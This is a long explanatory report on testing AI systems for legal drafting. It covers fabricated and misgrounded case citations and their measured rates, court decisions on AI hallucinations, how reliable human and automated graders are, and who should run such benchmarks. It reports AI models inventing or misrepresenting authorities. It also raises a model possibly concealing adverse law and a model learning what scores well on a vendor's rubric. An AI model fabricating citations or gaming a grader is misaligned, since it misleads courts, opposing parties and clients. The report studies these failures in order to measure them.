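Looking up references catches most fabricated cases, but failing to find a case doesn't prove it is fake. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI checkers that searched CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about 66% of them as hallucinated. OpenAI's GPT-5, which more often looked elsewhere, flagged 25%.

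If the checker can get the full opinion, a text search will expose a fabricated quotation. To check whether a case is still good law, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated earlier decisions. CourtListener doesn't have that information. The checker may also have to read the later decision, because a court can reject one part of a ruling and leave the rest standing.

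Catching a misgrounded citation takes a reader who follows the argument. The company wants to cite *McBoyle* because the Supreme Court refused to stretch the word "vehicle" in a criminal law. But the Court reasoned that the word makes people picture something moving on land, as the robots do. Someone who checks only that the case exists and concerns vehicles will miss that it partly helps the city. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, argues that such errors can be more dangerous than fabricated cases because the citation looks credible. He works for Thomson Reuters, which sells research tools, but his point seems right.

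A lawyer can correct one kind of citation error and leave another. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in a brief that the plaintiffs' side had revised with AI. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

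An omitted case is even harder to catch, because the brief contains no citation to check. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if they know of it and the opponent hasn't cited it. The wheelbarrow ruling arguably qualifies, though it wouldn't settle the question about robots, because a person walks behind a wheelbarrow. A brief that omits the ruling is equally incomplete whether the AI concealed it or never found it.

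### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,334 decisions

The first famous case of AI fabrication was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023, two lawyers filed a document citing six fabricated cases, according to LeanLaw. ChatGPT had produced them. The New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal-data company, notes that he penalized the lawyers because he found bad faith in their "conscious avoidance" and their false and misleading statements to the court.

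Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a decision only if the court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, according to its scope note.

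Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. When Vaquill AI analysed it on 12 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 entries came from the United States. Of those, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The AI tool is on record in only 117 of the lawyers' cases. ChatGPT is the most common tool, but roughly 30 to 40 of the cases involve a product sold to lawyers.

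Most of the entries don't record a punishment. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyers' cases, and when lawyers had to pay, the median amount was $3,000.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counted 2,203 entries in October and found that 933 of them (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. A test that checks only for invented cases would miss this problem.

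The number of new entries seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. Later additions may reduce the fall, because he relies partly on referrals and recent decisions may take a while to reach him. Entries involving American lawyers, however, had risen from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 in 2026 by 12 October.

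### Why the count gives no error rate

Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so we can't turn this count into an error rate. If American lawyers had used AI on 100,000 filings by 12 October 2026, the 361 entries would amount to one recorded failure in about 280 filings. If they had used it on ten million, the rate would be one in about 28,000.

The number of failures is also uncertain, because the database contains only those that a court noticed and wrote about. In Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025), nearly 70% of surveyed lawyers said they used AI in legal research, and Bloomberg Law infers that hallucinations are far more common than reports suggest. But if so many lawyers use AI, there must also be very many filings in which nobody found anything wrong. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things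 considered".

### Rates per answer and rates per citation

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by giving an AI system a fixed set of tasks and checking everything it produces. The best-known study of this kind, Stanford's *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve legal documents before they answer. It counted an answer as hallucinated if the answer was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it, so a tool could fail without inventing anything.

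By this definition, the tools hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of their answers. That was better than GPT-4, but Magesh and colleagues concluded that the companies had overstated their products' reliability. The study tested tools from the GPT-4 era, so its results are dated. And because an answer may contain several citations or none, the rates don't show what share of citations are wrong.

Liu and colleagues measured that share. They asked eight generations of ChatGPT models, each the default for free users at some point, to draft the same 92 legal documents. The requests resembled filings that had got people into trouble. They checked more than 8,000 case citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. They did not count misgrounded citations, so the true error rates were higher.

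The rate fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which may improve the arguments but gives the checker more work.

Even a low error rate per citation can leave many briefs with at least one wrong citation. If a brief has *n* citations and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The table applies this formula to briefs with 30 citations.

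| Error rate per citation | Where the rate comes from | Briefs with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Early GPT-3.5 | Nearly 100% |
| 6.57% | GPT-5.1 | 87% |
| 1.23% | Best GPT-4o release | 31% |
| 1% | Hypothetical | 26% |
| 0.1% | Hypothetical | 3% |

For 99% of such briefs to have no citation errors, the error rate would have to be about one in 3,000 citations. Longer briefs would need an even lower rate. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations, and even at an error rate of 0.1%, a brief with 1,000 citations would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

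In practice, more briefs would be clean than the formula predicts, because errors probably cluster, as they do on Harvey's tasks.

GPT-5.1 is more than a year old, and a system that looks up cases before citing them should do better. But no one seems to have published how often the best systems of 2026 fabricate citations when they search for their own authorities. This is surprising, because the rate would be easy to measure. The closest evidence comes from a test that supplies all the documents.

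### Artificial Analysis's hallucination gate

Artificial Analysis calls its score on Harvey's tasks a "hallucination-gated" all-pass rate because a single material hallucination cancels the credit for a task. The judges check the work against the client file and classify each false statement they confirm as material or minor. A material hallucination would mislead a reader on a substantive point. A minor one is a real mistake that is unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, and it carries no penalty.

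The gate has very different effects on different models:

| Model | Criterion pass rate | Material hallucinations per task | Gated all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder | 95.1% | 0.89 | 10.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Artificial Analysis does not publish the scores these models would get without the gate, but Astra for Law's would be at most about three percentage points higher. It averages 0.03 hallucinations per task, so at most 3% of its tasks can contain one.

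Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets more criteria than any other model in the table but passes fewer than half as many tasks as Astra for Law. In Vals AI's version of the test, which has no such gate, Gemini 4 Argon met a similar share of the criteria (96.3%) and passed 27.1% of the tasks. If Muse Spark would have passed about as many without the gate, the gate removes roughly two thirds of its passes. This estimate is rough because the two versions use different judges.

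The best models' results are encouraging. If a brief has 30 citations and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 3% of briefs would contain an error. At most 3% of Astra for Law's documents contain a material hallucination. But Harvey's tasks are closed-universe, meaning the model works only from the documents it is given, so the judges are mostly catching invented facts about contracts and emails. A model that reports a client's file accurately could still invent a precedent when it has to find the law itself.

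A case of first impression makes this more likely, because the precedent that the writer wants may not exist. Demir tested models in a similar situation. Each question gave a passage from a court opinion that cited a case, and the model had to choose what the cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct answer with a similar ruling from another case and made "none of these" the right choice. The six language models still picked a wrong ruling between 38% and 86% of the time.

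Most of these were small, cheap models that Demir ran with little reasoning, so leading models would probably do better. He also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked a wrong ruling only 30% of the time, but it answered "none of these" to 26% of the questions that had a correct ruling. A brief-writer with the same habit would invent or misuse fewer cases but leave out some good ones.

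### The case for no fabrications at all

Courts depend on lawyers to be candid about the law. A judge with hundreds of cases can't research every point from scratch, so she has to assume that the authorities in a brief exist and that someone has read them. The judge in *Mata* called the submission of fake opinions "an abuse of the adversary system", and Liu and colleagues list later courts that have repeated the phrase.

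Fabricated citations also harm people who did nothing wrong. Opposing lawyers have to search for a case that isn't there, and confirming that it doesn't exist can take longer than reading a real one. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Judge Linda Kevins of New York as saying that invented opinions can also damage the reputations of the judges named as their authors.

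An invented case, unlike a mistyped page number, shows that nobody read the case before relying on it, which gives the judge good reason to doubt the brief's other citations. On this view, a brief that contains one invented case should fail however good the rest is, and even a 0.1% error rate is too high if the errors are fabrications.

### The case for judging AI by lawyers' own error rate

Lawyers make citation errors too. Benjamin Sobel of the University of Wisconsin Law School and two co-authors examined citations in millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025. According to their summary, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), about 6% of the citations were defective each year, including the years before lawyers had chatbots. At that rate, the formula above gives an 84% chance that a brief with 30 citations would contain at least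 one defect.

Other, less systematic evidence of human error comes from Liu and colleagues, who built their test from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Their AI checker found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes one of them, a faulty reference to *Vela v. City of Houston*. Nobody seems to monitor such errors routinely. The legal writing expert Bryan Garner notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations.

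Sobel and his co-authors found no spike in invalid citations after generative AI arrived. They argue that a hallucinated citation and a human mistake can look identical, so courts should treat the same error the same way whether a person or an AI made it. A test of AI could follow the same principle. If lawyers get 6% of their citations wrong and an AI gets 2% wrong, it would be odd for the test to pass the lawyers but fail the AI.

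This argument is strong against anyone who demands perfect citations from a machine but has never counted the errors in human briefs. However, the 6% figure is not a good standard for fabrications. Sobel and his co-authors point out that a technically imperfect citation often still works. If a lawyer swaps two digits in a reference, a clerk can usually find the case by its name, but no search will find an invented case such as *Parcel Robotics v. City of Dayton*.

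The difference between these errors may also help explain the missing spike. GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% is close to the human rate of 6%. Even if ChatGPT had drafted a large share of the filings in 2025, the total number of invalid citations might hardly have changed, although more of them would have led to no case.

Liu and colleagues say invented cases were rare before language models. If so, holding AI to the human rate separately for each kind of error would be nearly as strict about invented cases as allowing none. The two sides disagree mainly about the other errors, above all misgrounded citations.

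Nobody seems to have published a rate of misgrounded citations in lawyers' briefs, and even trained readers do not always agree on what counts as one. In Verma's *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged whether citations supported the statements attached to them. Some citations were genuine, and in others Verma had changed the case or the page number. On average, the analysts' judgments matched the expected answers 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. The sample included only 23 citations of each type, and some altered citations may have happened to be defensible.

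If readers disagree this often, a brief with 30 citations could fail a standard that allows no misgrounded citations only because of who checked it. A fairer test would have the same readers mark the AI's brief and several lawyers' briefs without knowing which is which, then compare the rates of misgrounded citations. This comparison isn't needed for fabricated cases, because readers with access to a complete database will agree on whether a case exists.

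### Letting somebody check the draft

Another objection to counting errors in an AI's draft is that law firms don't file drafts. Professional rules apply to the document that reaches the court, and two proposed rules would still allow errors in the first draft. Demir describes a proposed Texas rule under which anyone who signs a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

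Even a moderately good check would help a great deal. Suppose an AI invents 1% of its citations, and a checker catches 90% of the fake ones, which the writer then replaces with real cases. The rate of fake citations falls to 0.1%, and the share of 30-citation briefs containing at least one falls from 26% to 3%. This assumes that the checker isn't prone to the same errors as the writer. A copy of the same model might be, at least if it relied on memory instead of looking the cases up.

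AI checkers are already good at catching errors that a lookup can expose. In tests by Liu and colleagues, every model except the smallest found more than 80% of the non-existent cases. GPT-5 also found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often omit the official page numbers. It also raised many false alarms, and only about 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, run in the company's Claude Code software, was correct in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors.

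Verma's results show the same trade-off on a harder problem. He gave models a citation together with the text it referred to, so they didn't have to find the text themselves. The models noticed at least 93% of the time when he substituted an unrelated case. When he kept the right case but changed the page, they noticed 52% to 83% of the time in briefs, and less often in court opinions. They tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic, even if it didn't support the statement.

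Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two best models at catching wrong pages in Verma's test on briefs, where it caught 83% of them. It also flagged 12% of the sound citations, which would mean three or four false alarms in a 30-citation brief. Claude Opus 4.6 would raise only one or two, but it missed 46% of the wrong pages. A lawyer would probably prefer Gemini, since reading four extra pages takes minutes and a misgrounded citation could lose her client the argument. Demir found that accepting the best language model's answer only when a second, cheaper model agreed cut its wrong citations by half.

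Human checkers don't guarantee accurate citations either. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned he had cited an invented case, promised not to repeat the mistake, and then repeated it. Large firms have more people to check their work, but Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American firms, was also called out for hallucinated citations.

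Testers can reasonably allow the citations to be checked. If a lawyer does the checking, the testers should record how many errors the lawyer found and how long it took, so that the AI doesn't get credit for the lawyer's work. A draft is still professional if the lawyer spends ten minutes correcting one page number, but not if the lawyer has to replace four invented cases and rebuild the argument that depended on them.

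## Whether graders can recognise professional quality

Two careful readers can agree that every citation in a brief is sound and still disagree about whether the brief is good. Most results about AI and professional work depend on experts' opinions of quality, whether they choose between two deliverables or write the rubric for an automated grader, so the results are unreliable if those opinions are unreliable.

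### Checking a grader without an answer key

In July 2026, Guha, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *There is no free benchmark* that a brief's persuasiveness may depend on the judge and the opposing party, so a test needs extra graders to average out individual tastes. Contracts are no easier to grade. In Stanford Law School's podcast *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a contracts teacher says that even academics don't agree on what a good contract is.

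One way to check graders would be to show them both sides' briefs from old cases and see whether they pick the winner's. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *JudgmentBench* that a grader who reliably picked winners might only be good at spotting which side had the stronger legal position.

Researchers can test graders by making some versions of a document worse on purpose and seeing whether the graders notice. This is a better check than measuring how often graders agree with one another, because they can agree for a bad reason, such as all liking long answers.

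### How often GDPval's experts agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between graders in GDPval, OpenAI's blind comparison of AI work with professionals' work. They scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the gap between their scores, so if one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, they half agree. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between OpenAI's automated grader and the experts.

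Both figures overstate how well the graders agree, because two graders who flipped coins would agree half the time. Above that baseline, the automated grader agreed with experts about three quarters as much as a second expert did. It also agreed less with experts about work from OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it is built on GPT-5 and models often rate their own output more highly. OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ones the automated grader could not grade. Some of them required internet access, which the grader lacks, and it also handles sounds other than speech poorly.

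Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to the models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but some of the effect is probably due to chance. If experts reject a model's work 87.5% of the time and never call a tie, two graders rejecting work at random at that rate would still agree on 78% of its deliverables.

Experts often disagree about which deliverable is better, but that doesn't make GDPval's averages wrong. Suppose an AI's work is better in 90% of comparisons and graders pick the wrong side 20% of the time, at random. The AI would win 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, so they make a strong AI look weaker than it is, but they can't raise an inferior AI's win rate above 50%.

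Recruiting more graders would not remove any bias they share, so it matters whether experts reward style. Salinas and colleagues found that surface features explained only part of law professors' preference for AI answers, but those answers were short and of similar length.

### Rubrics against comparisons

Yang and colleagues tested rubrics against comparative judgement, in which a lawyer picks the better of two documents. They used the same tasks and the same pool of lawyers for both. Both methods are common in legal AI, but researchers rarely explain why they chose one over the other.

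The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private benchmark that Harvey compiled in 2024. Fourteen concerned litigation, such as drafting counterarguments to a summary judgment brief, and 16 concerned transactions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote versions of each document at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". Its instructions specified the level of six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged that the differences between versions resembled those in associates' work.

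Fifty-one lawyers then graded the documents. Eleven worked at two large American firms and took part through their pro bono programmes, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. They had a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer either scored three versions against the rubric or compared them in pairs, never both. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

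| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where pooled judgments put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
| Tasks where they put "excellent" above "good" | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks where they put "good" above "intermediate" | 93% | 60% |
| Median time for each judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Comparisons did better than rubrics on every measure, for both litigation and transactional tasks. For litigation, the average correlation between the rubrics' order and the intended order was 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match. For transactional work it was −0.09, no better than chance.

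A single comparison was still wrong a third of the time. The pooled results are much more accurate because about 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels for each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Adding graders doesn't help the rubrics in the same way, because the average scores settle into the order the rubric produces, even if that order is wrong.

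The lawyers' individual opinions varied a lot. Two lawyers judging the same pair of levels favoured the same one only 55.3% of the time, almost exactly what we would expect if each had independently favoured the better level 66.9% of the time. However, they usually saw different versions of the documents, so this figure understates how often they would have agreed about the same text.

The rubrics did badly mostly because a better and a worse version earned the same points on about three quarters of the individual criteria. A defender of rubrics could say that they are meant to check whether a document contains what it must, and Claude's "intermediate" memo often did. The result doesn't show that the rubrics in Harvey's newer Legal Agent Benchmark are equally poor. The BigLaw Bench rubrics were short, with between 2 and 26 criteria, while the newer ones have about 60 per task, many of them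 tied to facts that Harvey planted in the file.

Harvey supplied the tasks and one of the co-authors. The result is more believable because it is awkward for Harvey, whose main benchmark uses rubrics. Still, an associate can learn from a rubric that the memo left out a deadline, but from a comparison only that somebody else's memo was better.

### Whether lawyers preferred the longer document

Claude's better versions were nearly always longer, so a grader who always picked the longer document would have picked the one with the higher intended quality in 99.3% of the comparisons.

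Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker document in some pairs so that it was longer than the "excellent" one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs. They had originally preferred the "excellent" version 70.3% of the time, but now preferred it less than half the time (43.7%).

If extra length helps either document equally, it added about 13.3 percentage points to the "excellent" version's win rate, half of the 26.7 points that version lost when the lengths were reversed. Without that advantage, its win rate would have been 57.0%. Length thus accounts for about two thirds of its original 20.3-point lead over chance. The estimate is rough, and factors other than length could account for anywhere from 6% to 57% of the lead.

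Some of this may be good judgment, because a longer memo often covers more. But a judge with a full docket is unlikely to want a longer brief for its own sake. The lawyers also spent less than two minutes on a typical comparison, far too little time to check a memo against its sources, so the study mostly measured first impressions. GDPval's experts spent over an hour. A test of briefs could avoid much of the problem by giving everyone the same word limit and requiring graders to write down their reasons.

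The more experienced graders matched the intended order less often. Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice favoured the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less, though the senior group had only seven lawyers and the junior group three. Perhaps senior lawyers are less impressed by length, or want something other than Claude's idea of excellence. If length is the reason, a test graded by junior lawyers could reward briefs that senior lawyers might find far too long.

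### How well AI grades legal work

Yang and colleagues gave the same work to eight AI models, all of which also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher level 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. This doesn't show that it judges legal work better than lawyers do, because an older Claude model wrote the documents, and "excellent" meant whatever that model produced when told to be excellent. Opus 4.8 may simply have recognised patterns in a related model's writing. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 82.0%, so that can't be the whole explanation, and length may be part of it.

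When GPT-5.4 graded with rubrics, it awarded the three levels an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, in the right order. But it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, so the "excellent" documents finished last. The longer documents may have given it more to object to. The lawyers' rubric scores barely improved when the researchers removed the deductions, so this problem was specific to the automated grader.

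Law exams allow another check, because a human examiner has already marked the answers. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models mark 87 answers by German law students on the country's scale of 0 to 18. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement between the models' marks and the examiner's, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. The penalty grows with the square of the gap between two marks, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

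Sixteen of the answers came from a five-hour mock exam in public law. In the exam problem, which closely resembled the robot case, a city had banned feeding pigeons and a resident was challenging an order to stop. Given the instructor's rubric and sample solution, GPT-5 reached 0.911, the same as trained human assistants. The other 71 answers came from a take-home paper in criminal law, where GPT-5 reached 0.599.

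A brief is more like the criminal law paper, which students had months to research. Their answers averaged about 6,600 words, compared with 1,500 for public law. Al Zubaer and colleagues suspect that the open-ended format made the marking harder. They had no figure for how well human graders agreed on that paper, so 0.599 could be poor or close to the best that people manage. Each set of answers also concerned just one case, and 16 is a small sample for declaring an AI equal to a human examiner.

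As a grader, GPT-5 scored 0.576 in public law without the rubric or the sample solution, 0.846 with only the rubric, and 0.793 with only the sample solution. An automated grader will therefore probably be least reliable where nobody can write a model answer in advance, as in a case of first impression.

A newer model isn't necessarily a better grader, either. Given all the same guidance, GPT-5.1 reached only 0.361 in public law and 0.086 in criminal law. Testers need to check an automated grader against human experts whenever they change the model. For *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal practice, three legal experts graded a sample of answers, and the researchers chose the model whose scores best matched the experts'. By contrast, when Artificial Analysis launched its version of Harvey's benchmark, it chose Gemini 3.1 Pro because the model's grading was well calibrated against a panel of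 other leading AI models. That comparison doesn't rule out mistakes that all the models make.

### What small grading errors do to all-or-nothing scores

Under all-pass grading, work fails the whole task if a grader wrongly fails it on one criterion. Harvey's Crestview task has 57 criteria. If a grader has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each one, a flawless memo passes only about 32% of the time (0.98⁵⁷).

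Mistakes in the other direction don't make up for this. A memo that misses one criterion passes only if the grader wrongly passes that criterion, which happens 2% of the time, and makes no mistake on the other 56, so it would pass about 0.6% of the time. A grader that errs equally often in both directions therefore greatly lowers the scores of good work.

The real error rate is probably lower than 2%, or else the errors cluster. On Vals AI's version of the benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon passes 27.1% of tasks. If a flawless answer passed only 32% of the time, Argon's answers would have to be flawless on about 86% of tasks, which is hard to believe. Some errors do cluster, though. Vals AI found and has since fixed a bug that kept the graders from seeing tracked changes in Word documents, so they couldn't properly assess a contract that an AI had marked up correctly.

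Vals AI averages the scores of two automated graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nobody settles their disagreements, so a task that only one of them passes counts as half a pass. Vals AI does not publish how often they disagree, but its scores can be used to calculate a possible range. Argon's 27.08% corresponds to 65 passes out of 240 verdicts, two for each of the 120 tasks. Since 65 is an odd number, the graders must have disagreed on at least one task, and they could have disagreed on as many as 65.

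Averaging across graders reduces the influence of one eccentric grader, which is why Grupen and colleagues average across graders from several model families in Harvey's own runs. But if each grader passes the flawless memo only 32% of the time, its average pass rate is still 32%.

Voting on each criterion would work much better. If three graders each wrongly fail the flawless memo on a given criterion 2% of the time, independently, at least two will do so only about 0.12% of the time. The memo would then pass about 93% of the time. The gain would be smaller if graders tended to misread the same passages, which seems likely.

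Lawyers can also settle disagreements between AI judges. HumanSignal, whose software LegalBenchmarks.ai used for its study of contract drafting, describes a system in which two AI judges assessed each draft and legal experts made the final decision when the judges disagreed. The experts also made spot checks, which matter because both judges can make the same mistake. This system costs much less than having lawyers grade every draft.

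### The argument that nobody put in the rubric

The robot ordinance says that no person shall "bring" a vehicle into a park. Suppose the rubric for the company's brief in this invented example has criteria for the purpose of the rule, fair warning, recent state laws and the absurdity of banning wheelchairs. One brief also argues that nobody brought the robot into the park, because it drove in by itself. The city would reply that sending a robot is a way of bringing it, but a judge who doesn't want to define "vehicle" might be glad of another way to decide the case.

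This argument earns no points under the rubric. It could even lose points, since the BigLaw Bench rubrics penalise irrelevant material and a grader might consider the argument irrelevant. This can happen with any rubric, but it is a particular danger in a case of first impression. The rubric's author has to predict which arguments matter, without the earlier decisions and textbooks that list them for a settled question, and finding arguments that others have missed is part of an advocate's skill.

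Rubric writers can word the criteria more generally. "Gives a plausible reading of the ordinance's text" would cover the argument about "bring", but the grader would then have to decide what is plausible, and the rubric was supposed to replace that kind of judgment. German examiners already accept that graders must make such judgments. Al Zubaer and colleagues note that students can reach the same conclusion by different legally coherent routes, and that graders must assess each one for correctness, consistency and soundness.

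Another solution is to write the rubric in two stages. Its writers would draft it, read a sample of the briefs, add any good arguments they had missed and then grade every brief against the final version. Yang and colleagues suggest using the rubric to inform a comparison rather than to produce a score, and cite work that derives rubrics from comparisons. Harvey has also run comparisons in which lawyers choose between two outputs without predetermined criteria and explain their choices. Those explanations would be a good source of criteria that nobody had thought of.

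In *LegalBench2*, Guha (2026) ranks AI responses by the preferences of several lawyers instead of by a fixed standard of correctness. He argues that legal quality is a matter of degree and that experts may reasonably disagree about it. He also proposes separate leaderboards for individual lawyers, so that a partner could choose the AI that writes the briefs she likes. This is useful for buying software, but it makes it harder to say that an AI has matched the profession, because a model could meet one lawyer's standard and fall short of her colleague's.

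### Who should own the test

Whoever runs a benchmark chooses the tasks, examples, measurements and systems, how to run those systems, and how much to publish. Guha and colleagues argue that each choice lets a company favour its own product. It can pick tasks its product does well on, report only the average so that weak areas don't show, or test many versions and publish the best.

Paxton AI, which sells legal software, advertised more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The test asked whether one case had explicitly overruled another, which is so easy that programs that only check which words appear get nearly everything right. Google reported that Gemini beat GPT-4 on a well-known test of general knowledge, but it had used an unusual prompting method, and GPT-4 scored higher when both models were tested under the same conditions. Stanford measured a 33% hallucination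 rate in Thomson Reuters' research tool, and the company replied that its own tests showed about 10%. Without knowing how the company built its test, nobody can tell why the figures differ.

Companies still run many of the tests. Thomson Reuters reported its CoCounsel results on its own CoCoBench tasks. Harvey trains its legal model in environments with the same structure as its benchmark's tasks, where an AI judge rewards the model for satisfying a rubric. This is legitimate, since practice on realistic legal work should make a model better at it, but the model may also learn what tends to score well on Harvey's rubrics. Keeping the test tasks secret stops a model from memorising them but doesn't remove this advantage.

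Guha and colleagues don't think any existing group is well placed to take over. Law firms know how lawyers use AI, but they compete with one another and have reason to keep useful results to themselves. Academics are more independent and know how to run a rigorous test, but they lack money and access to confidential work. Journals also give them little credit for retesting each new model, and they usually have to publish their tasks, which lets developers train on them. Governments and bar associations have a duty to the public but lack the technical expertise.

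Their proposals therefore depend on the budget. With plenty of money, one independent body, like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would do everything. NIST has tested face recognition since 1994 on images it keeps private. With about a tenth as much money, a consortium could divide the work. Public bodies would lead in choosing the tasks, academics would design the test, law firms would provide money and legal expertise, and developers would give technical support. Bar associations could count lawyers' help towards their compulsory training.

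The consortium seems the most practical option for testing briefs. The main cost is expert readers, and Yang and colleagues have shown that large firms will lend some of theirs through pro bono programmes. But the firms might steer the test towards their own kind of work. A consortium also wouldn't settle how to grade a brief, since independent experts disagree about quality too.

With even less money, Guha and colleagues would fund small, specific tests, starting with tools for people who can't afford a lawyer. That is sensible because a tenant facing eviction can't check a chatbot's advice the way a law firm can. Under this priority, briefs in novel appeals would rank near the bottom.

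## Which case, which lawyer and which working conditions

Even graders who never made a mistake couldn't decide whether an AI writes briefs as well as a lawyer without knowing which case the brief is for, which lawyers the AI is compared with, and how much time and help each side gets. Two people can make opposite forecasts about "a brief as good as a lawyer's" because they are imagining different tests.

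### How new the case is

Forecasters often ask for a brief in a "novel" case, but some cases are much more novel than others. In the delivery-robot appeal, suppose the state's highest court has already held that a "vehicle" in a park ordinance is anything with wheels and a motor. A robot that runs on rubber tracks would then present new facts under settled law. The lawyers would argue whether tracks count as wheels, and most of the brief would apply a known rule.

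Now suppose that two lower appeals courts in the state have ruled on delivery robots and reached opposite results, which lawyers call a split. The company's lawyers have to persuade the highest court that one of the two reasoned better, but the main arguments on both sides have already been published.

A case can be one of first impression even if courts in other states have already answered the question, because their decisions aren't binding. Most forecasters probably have in mind the strictest version, in which no court anywhere has answered it, though few specify this.

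Some evidence suggests that conflicting law is hard for AI. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) gives AI agents research questions that practising lawyers wrote, and uses all-pass grading. Across all the models, agents passed 28.4% of all questions, but only 20.7% of those that required reconciling several authorities, for example because courts disagreed. Every model did worse on those questions than on the rest.

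But lawyers may find such questions just as hard. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, the 2025 study in which four AI products beat lawyers at legal research, included 14 questions on the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these averaged 14 points lower than on the other questions, and the lawyers also did significantly worse on them. Only ChatGPT did about as well on these as on the others. In the study of contract law professors, the AI's lead was no smaller where the law was vague or conflicting. So a low AI score on unsettled law doesn't show that AI is further behind lawyers there.

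### Cases the model may have read

Lawyers have to know the law, so a model that has read *McBoyle* has no unfair advantage over a lawyer who has read it. But if the model has read the briefs and the decision in the case it is arguing, it may be repeating someone else's work. Unikowsky's experiment with *Williams v. Reed* may have had this weakness. The problem is worse with famous cases, because scholars may have spent decades publishing better arguments than the original lawyers made.

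This contamination can happen by accident. Guha and colleagues cite benchmarks that became unusable after their data appeared online and ended up in training sets collected from the web.

One remedy is to use cases filed after the model's training data ends. The tester collects the AI's brief before the lawyers file theirs, then compares the two. This way, the tester doesn't have to pay lawyers to write a brief for the test. But a case can't be reused to test a newer model that has trained on it, and questions that no court has decided come up irregularly.

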